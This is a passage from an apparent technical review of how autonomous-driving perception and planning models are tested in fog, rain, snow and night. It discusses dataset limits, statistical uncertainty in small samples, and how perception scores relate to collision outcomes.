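The November 2026 study by Mahin and colleagues gives a similar warning for five detectors trained on clear images. The table gives each detector's relative drop on ACDC's images:

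| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

A tester who looked only at fog would have passed all five, yet each lost more than half of its score at night.

The rain results are not reliable for ACDC. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images from the dataset, but it has only 1,000 labelled rain images, and its makers published the labels of 500. The counts for fog, snow and night, between 487 and 496, fit the public labels. In their description of the data, Mahin and colleagues do not explain the extra rain images, which could be duplicates or come from another source. The contrast between fog and night does not depend on the rain results.

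The size of the drop at night depends heavily on a few large vehicles. ACDC's night images in this study contain 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars, but each class counts for a quarter of the mAP. YOLO11m found five of the 22 trucks, and its average precision for trucks fell by 91 percent. Its average score for cars and people alone fell from 73.5 to 53.5, a drop of 27 percent, compared with 54 percent for all four classes. Leaving out buses and trucks reduces DETR's drop from 63 to 39 percent. The four-class mAP therefore overstates the loss for the most common road users, but night is still much worse than fog, where YOLO11m's score for cars and people fell by about 5 percent.

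The content of the scenes also makes fog look easy for detectors. Shapiro and colleagues found that objects in ACDC's adverse images are larger on average than those in its clear images, and that foggy images contain fewer objects from the classes that are hard to detect than clear or night images do. Part of the difference in detector performance between fog and night therefore comes from the objects in the images.

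In tests by Mahin and colleagues, the three YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated in every condition, including night. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct, stayed below 0.022. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.26 at night, and DETR's from 0.44 to 0.58. The measure covers only the boxes that a detector predicts, so a well-calibrated YOLO detector can still miss many pedestrians.

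### Large pretrained models

Most of the networks in these tests were trained on fairly small collections of labelled images. Newer segmentation models build on large networks that have already learned general visual features from huge, varied image collections. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of models designed to work in conditions they were not trained for, describes the move to such networks as a paradigm shift that brought significant gains.

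Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, combine two of these networks. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. The researchers leave both unchanged and train the rest of their model, SIFR, on clear Cityscapes images. They compare it on ACDC with earlier models that also had no ACDC training:

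| Model | Basis | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | conventional network | 64.3 | 24.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| HGFormer (2023) | transformer | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| CMFormer (2024) | transformer | 77.8 | 33.7 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| REIN (2024) | large pretrained network | 79.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| FADA (2024) | large pretrained network | 80.2 | 57.4 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
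| SIFR (2026) | two large pretrained networks | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

From RobustNet to SIFR, the score at night more than doubled and the score in fog rose by 19 points, but night is still almost 26 points behind fog. Recent gains have also been larger in fog. SIFR beat FADA by 3.5 points there but by only 0.5 at night, and it scored slightly lower than FADA in rain.

The ten models that Bai and colleagues compare rank in nearly the same order in fog as at night, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Fog scores therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones, but they are less useful for choosing between models of the same generation. CMFormer beat HGFormer by about 8 points in fog and lost to it by 19 at night.

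These large pretrained models score nearly as well on ACDC without its labels as the best models trained on them. In 2021 the best network trained on clear Cityscapes images scored 43.7 over all of ACDC's test images, and the best one trained on ACDC's labels scored 75.0. Shapiro and colleagues list scores of 77.6 for REIN and 77.9 for VLTSeg, neither of which used images from ACDC. The highest score that Leta and colleagues list for a model trained on ACDC's labels is 78.4. The difference between the best results with and without weather labels has shrunk from 31 points to about half a point, although the models compared have different designs.

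Shapiro and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They trained REIN further on ACDC's clear images alone, or on its clear and adverse images together, and tested both versions on the validation images:

| REIN's ACDC training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 |
| Clear and adverse | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 |

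Labels from adverse conditions still helped, by about 2 points in fog, 4 in rain and at night, and 6 in snow. The gain was smallest in fog, which researchers have studied most. Even with these labels, the night score remained almost 17 points below the score in clear conditions. More night labels might help further, since ACDC has only 400 night training images, but much of the remaining loss may be due to detail that the camera never captured.

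The varied image collections used for pretraining probably include plenty of snowy streets and night scenes, so a model may have learned from images of bad weather without any weather labels. The results show that a developer can now manage with few labelled weather images for training, but not that a model can learn to handle night scenes from clear images alone.

### Vision-language models

Some developers now use vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, to interpret driving scenes. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of these models in July 2026 on real recordings from K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and radar measurements. The researchers turned the lidar and radar measurements into overhead pictures of the scene and wrote more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about some 1,300 moments of driving.

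One group of questions asks whether a given sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all. A random guess among the three levels would be right about a third of the time. The table gives the accuracy in percent for three of the tested models and for two versions of the researchers' own model, ObsDrive:

| Model | Normal | Rain | Sleet | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 53.6 | 48.2 | 37.8 |
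| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| Dolphins | 50.7 | 48.1 | 28.4 | 22.7 | 39.6 |
| ObsDrive, trained in normal weather | 65.4 | 60.4 | 38.4 | 37.1 | 53.5 |
| ObsDrive, also trained in bad weather | 68.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 65.8 |

In tests by Yan and colleagues, only three of the ten models with usable results by weather did best in normal weather, although the researchers conclude that most models do. They report results by weather for eleven of the 14 models, but Perception-R1's five figures are identical to another model's and do not fit its overall score, so they look like a copying error. GPT-5 scored 14 points higher in sleet than in normal weather, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in fog. Both have since had successors, and Gemini helped to refine the questions and reference labels, which may have favoured it.

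ObsDrive gives clearer evidence that a test in fog can miss a weakness in snow. After training only in normal weather, by day and night, the model kept 82 percent of its normal-weather accuracy in fog but only 57 percent in snow, its worst condition. In snow it was less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from, which scored 44.1 percent. Further training on fog, rain, sleet and snow together brought its accuracy in all four to between 63 and 67 percent.

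The effect of a condition also depends on the task. Yan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on DriveBench, which adds generated darkness and weather to camera images. Darkness lowered the model's accuracy on perception questions the most, from 42.8 to 36.2 percent. On questions about driving behaviour, darkness made no difference, while fog lowered accuracy from 60.5 to 56.8 percent.

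## What present test sets can and cannot show

Researchers often publish scores for bad weather without a margin of error, although some of the scores depend on only a few dozen objects. Mahin and colleagues tested their detectors on 490 foggy images from ACDC. The images contain 2,134 cars but only 238 people and 23 buses, and the mAP weights each class equally. The researchers also trained each detector only once, so their scores don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

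### How much 23 buses can show

Three of the five detectors found 17 of the 23 buses, a recall of 74 percent. Another 23 buses in similar fog would probably have given a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share found, n is the number of objects and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 17 of 23 buses, the interval runs from 54 to 87 percent. YOLO11m found 19, which gives 63 to 93 percent.

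Both detectors were tested on the same buses, so a sharper comparison counts only the buses that one detector found and the other missed. If YOLO11m found the same 17 buses as the other detector and two more, there are only two such disagreements, both in its favour. If the detectors were equally good, two disagreements would both favour the same one half the time. Reaching the usual 5 percent threshold for significance would take at least six disagreements, all favouring the same detector.

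The sample of people is larger but still limits what a tester can conclude. YOLO11m found 108 of the 238, or 45 percent, with an interval of 39 to 52 percent. A hypothetical detector that found all 238 would not have shown that it never misses anyone. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of missing none of them is

(1 − m)^238

which is 5 percent when m is 1.25 percent. A perfect result would therefore still be compatible with missing one person in 80.

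The few buses also affect the overall result for fog. YOLOv8n's average precision for buses was 65.6 in fog and 53.7 in clear weather, which helped keep its overall relative drop at zero. Without the buses, its mean score falls from 62.4 in clear weather to 59.1 in fog, a drop of 5 percent.

### Images from the same drive

These intervals assume that each object is an independent trial, which is rarely true of driving data. People filmed on the same foggy street share the same fog density, light and camera, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the next. A common correction for this is

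effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

where k is the number of objects per drive and r is the correlation between results within a drive. Suppose the 238 people came from 20 drives, about 12 on each, and r was only 0.1. They would then count as about 114 independent people, and finding them all would allow a miss rate of 2.6 percent instead of 1.25.

Sakaridis and colleagues reduced this problem in ACDC by choosing images at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. This avoids counting the same parked car many times, but the images from one drive still show the same spell of fog.

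Testers can also measure the uncertainty by resampling. They draw whole drives at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recompute the score, and do this a few thousand times. The spread of the scores gives the interval. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) resamples whole scenes because the 6,019 validation frames of nuScenes come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) resamples driving logs, each of which can contain several scenes. For four of the changes it examines, the interval includes zero, so the data can't establish whether the measure rose or fell. Neither study is about weather, but the method would work for any weather dataset that records which drive each image came from.

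### Empty combinations

A test set also has to cover the situations that a car might meet. With three kinds of weather (fog, rain and snow), three severities, day or night, and four types of road, there are

3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 combinations

ACDC has 3,000 images of fog, rain and snow, but each recording covers only one adverse condition, so the 36 combinations at night are empty. The 36 daytime combinations average 83 images each. If buses and people appeared as often as they do in the foggy images, 83 images would contain about four buses and 40 people. A detector that found all four buses could still have a true recall as low as 51 percent.

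Even this average overstates ACDC's coverage. Sakaridis and colleagues drove mainly in urban areas, so the highway and rural-road combinations probably have far fewer images. ACDC also does not grade the intensity of its weather, so nobody can sort the images into three levels, and because it contains only intense weather, the lightest level may be almost empty.

Other datasets fill some of the gaps. MUSES has 750 night images in fog, rain and snow, about 21 for each of the 36 combinations that ACDC lacks. Gohari and colleagues recorded four types of route but treated darkness as a separate condition, so their data doesn't combine it with fog, rain or snow.

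Filling every combination would take far more labelling. To estimate a recall of about 80 percent to within 5 points, a tester needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246 people

in each combination, assuming that the results are independent. Foggy images in ACDC contain about one person for every two images, so each combination would need roughly 500 images. The 24 combinations that involve fog would need about 12,000 images, whereas ACDC has 1,000 foggy images in total. Choosing busier scenes, as the makers of IDD-AW did, would reduce the number.

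### What else changes when fog arrives

Panwar and colleagues object that real fog comes "entangled with changes in lighting, traffic and scene content". Roads tend to be emptier in fog. Mahin and colleagues counted an average of 0.5 people in ACDC's foggy images, compared with 1.6 in snow and 1.7 at night. The clear American images contain 11 cars each, compared with just over four in the foggy Swiss ones.

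Such differences can even reverse the apparent effect of fog. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of near objects and 50 percent of distant ones in clear weather, and fog reduces these figures to 85 and 30 percent. If half of the objects in the clear images are near, the detector finds 70 percent overall. If 80 percent of the objects in the foggy images are near, it finds

0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 30 = 74 percent

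The overall score rose by 4 points in fog, although fog made both near and distant objects harder to detect. With the same mix of near and distant objects as in the clear images, the score in fog would have been 57.5 percent. Testers can correct for a difference in the mix by scoring near and distant objects separately and giving each group the same weight in both test sets, but they need enough objects in each group.

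Matched clear images such as ACDC's remove some of the other differences. They show the same buildings and road layout in the same country, so a tester can compare scores place by place. However, the traffic and the camera's position changed between ACDC's foggy drives and its clear ones, and the sun, the season and the leaves on the trees may have changed too. A lower score for things that don't move, such as road and sidewalk, is still fairly good evidence that the weather affected the result, but a lower score for people could be due to different people being in the images.

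Generated fog keeps all these things constant, but scores in it have predicted scores in real fog poorly. Testers currently have to choose between a controlled comparison in generated fog and a less controlled one in real fog.

### From a perception score to a driving outcome

A detector's score also doesn't measure whether the car would hit anything. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the best evidence that the two are related. It tests detectors in closed loop, where a simulated car acts on the detections and its actions affect what happens next. Common detection scores correlated strongly with how well the car drove. They were better predictors than a measure of how far the detector's errors shifted the planned path, which had a correlation of 0.78 with the driving score.

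The relationship between mAP and driving may be weaker among good detectors. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compares mAP with a score for how much detection errors change a planner's output. Over all the detectors submitted to a nuScenes challenge, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, but among those with an mAP above 45 it was only 0.47. A large loss of mAP in bad weather is therefore a reason to expect worse driving, but a difference of two or three points between good detectors is weak evidence of a difference in driving.

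Timing is one reason for the gap. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle avoided more collisions as its detection rate rose to about 75 percent, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of each lapse in detection mattered much more. A detector that sees a pedestrian 75 percent of the time over 10 seconds might miss every fourth frame, which is probably harmless, or it might miss the pedestrian for 2.5 seconds straight, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel 35 metres. ACDC's labelled images cannot be used to distinguish the two cases, because the spacing that makes them more independent also leaves out the frames in between.

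Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, connect computed weather with planned collisions. They tested driving models that turn camera images directly into a path for the next few seconds. From nuScenes they chose 691 moments with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist ahead on the car's path. They then degraded the images and checked whether the planned path would run into that road user's recorded positions. The table gives the collision rate on the original images and the change in percentage points for each kind of damage:

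| Images | AutoVLA | Qwen-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Computed fog | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Simulated dirt on the lens, covering the road user | +4.8 | +0.6 |
| The same dirt on the far side of the image | +0.7 | −0.1 |

An average over the image can mislead. The same amount of dirt clearly affected AutoVLA only when it covered the road user ahead. Qwen-Drive planned to travel about a metre less when dirt covered the road user, but it did not slow down in fog. Computed rain had no clear effect on AutoVLA, whose collision rate rose by 0.4 points, with 30 new collisions and 27 that disappeared.

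The fog result is less certain than it appears. The significance test treats the scenes as independent, but they come from only 80 drives, an average of almost nine scenes per drive. When Guo and Song added fog to 599 other scenes, AutoVLA's rate rose only from 19.8 to 20.8 percent, and Qwen-Drive's stayed at 5.2 percent.

They also ran both models on real recordings. AutoVLA collided more often in rain (35.5 percent) than by day (15.7 percent), while Qwen-Drive collided less often in rain (1.1 percent) than by day (3.5 percent). The rainy and daytime scenes are different, so these differences could come from the scenes rather than the rain. There were also too few rainy scenes, only 186, to show whether covering the road user led to more collisions in rain.

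Other studies use more ordinary traffic and find far lower collision rates. In *GraphWorld* (2026), the planner SparseDrive had average collision rates of 0.30 percent in simulated snow, 0.31 in rain and 0.36 in fog, while the study's own planner had rates of 0.16 or 0.17 percent. On the 6,019 validation frames of nuScenes, 0.17 percent would be about 10 frames and 0.36 percent about 22. Neighbouring frames can show the same near miss, so there may be fewer separate events.

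Improving path accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce collisions by the same proportion. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapts six driving models to severe synthetic fog. Adaptation recovered 58 percent of the path accuracy lost in fog but prevented only 23 percent of the extra collisions caused by fog.

Most of these collisions occur only in plans that no car carried out. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight methods and finds a correlation of 0.45 between a collision score for such plans and success in closed-loop driving. Closed-loop tests in bad weather are therefore more relevant, but the available ones can be very small. In *GSRAIN*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested the driving model UniAD in simulated rain. When another car cut in ahead, UniAD collided with it at 8.5 and 12 millimetres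 of rain an hour, but not at 1.2 or in clear weather. It did not hit a stationary car at any of these intensities. The researchers report only one result for each setting. In the clear-weather cut-in test, UniAD came within 0.11 seconds of a collision, so a small change unrelated to rain might have changed the outcome.

Collisions are rare even in larger closed-loop tests. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) reports 465 simulated runs for each of several perception set-ups, and between 2 and 8 runs per set-up ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. If two set-ups were equally safe, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 2 to 8 about one time in nine.

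The result also depends on the planner. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners received the correct positions of all objects in view of the cameras. One succeeded in 89.7 percent of the test events and the other in 56.8 percent. Even perfect detection in fog would not guarantee safe driving, so a weather test meant to predict collisions has to include the planner the car will use.

### What a systematic test would need

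A systematic test would begin by measuring the weather, recording visibility in metres for fog and rainfall in millimetres an hour for rain. Weather chambers and generators already provide these figures, but a team on the road would have to carry instruments to measure them. Many corruption benchmarks use severity levels from 1 to 5, which are a poor substitute because level 4 in one benchmark may not match level 4 in another.

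The test could start with 12 of the 72 combinations, chosen to include every pair of values, such as fog with night, fog with highway and the highest severity with night. These could still miss a failure that requires three values together, such as fog of the highest severity at night. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varies conditions two at a time in simulation, including fog density and the height of the sun, and plots the results as heat maps. It covers only stop-sign detection, but testers could use such maps to choose which combinations to record on real roads.

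For each combination, testers would report the number of objects in each class, the number of separate drives and an interval based on resampling those drives. They would need a clear recording from the same camera position, and some short, fully labelled sequences to measure how long a detector misses an object. They could also weight errors by their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes mAP for treating all errors equally, and proposes measuring how much effort a car would need to avoid the collision that an error could cause. Such a measure would give more weight to a missed pedestrian directly ahead than to a missed parked car across the road.

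Some published work already follows parts of this plan. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports path errors and collision rates for every type of corruption at each severity, so readers can see where a model begins to fail. But its corruptions are artificial, so the results share the uncertainty of other tests on generated data. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, outline datasets, metrics and protocols for standard robustness tests, but they propose these for future research and focus mainly on deliberate attacks.

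Mahin and colleagues propose verbal grades for their Weather Robustness Index, the share of its clear-weather score that a detector retains in bad weather. A detector that retains 80 to 89 percent is "moderately robust", and one that retains 70 to 79 percent is "moderately weak". Faster R-CNN retained 80.4 percent, which makes it "moderately robust". Its index would fall below 80 percent if its average precision for buses in fog were 4 points lower, and missing one more of the 23 buses could lower it that much.
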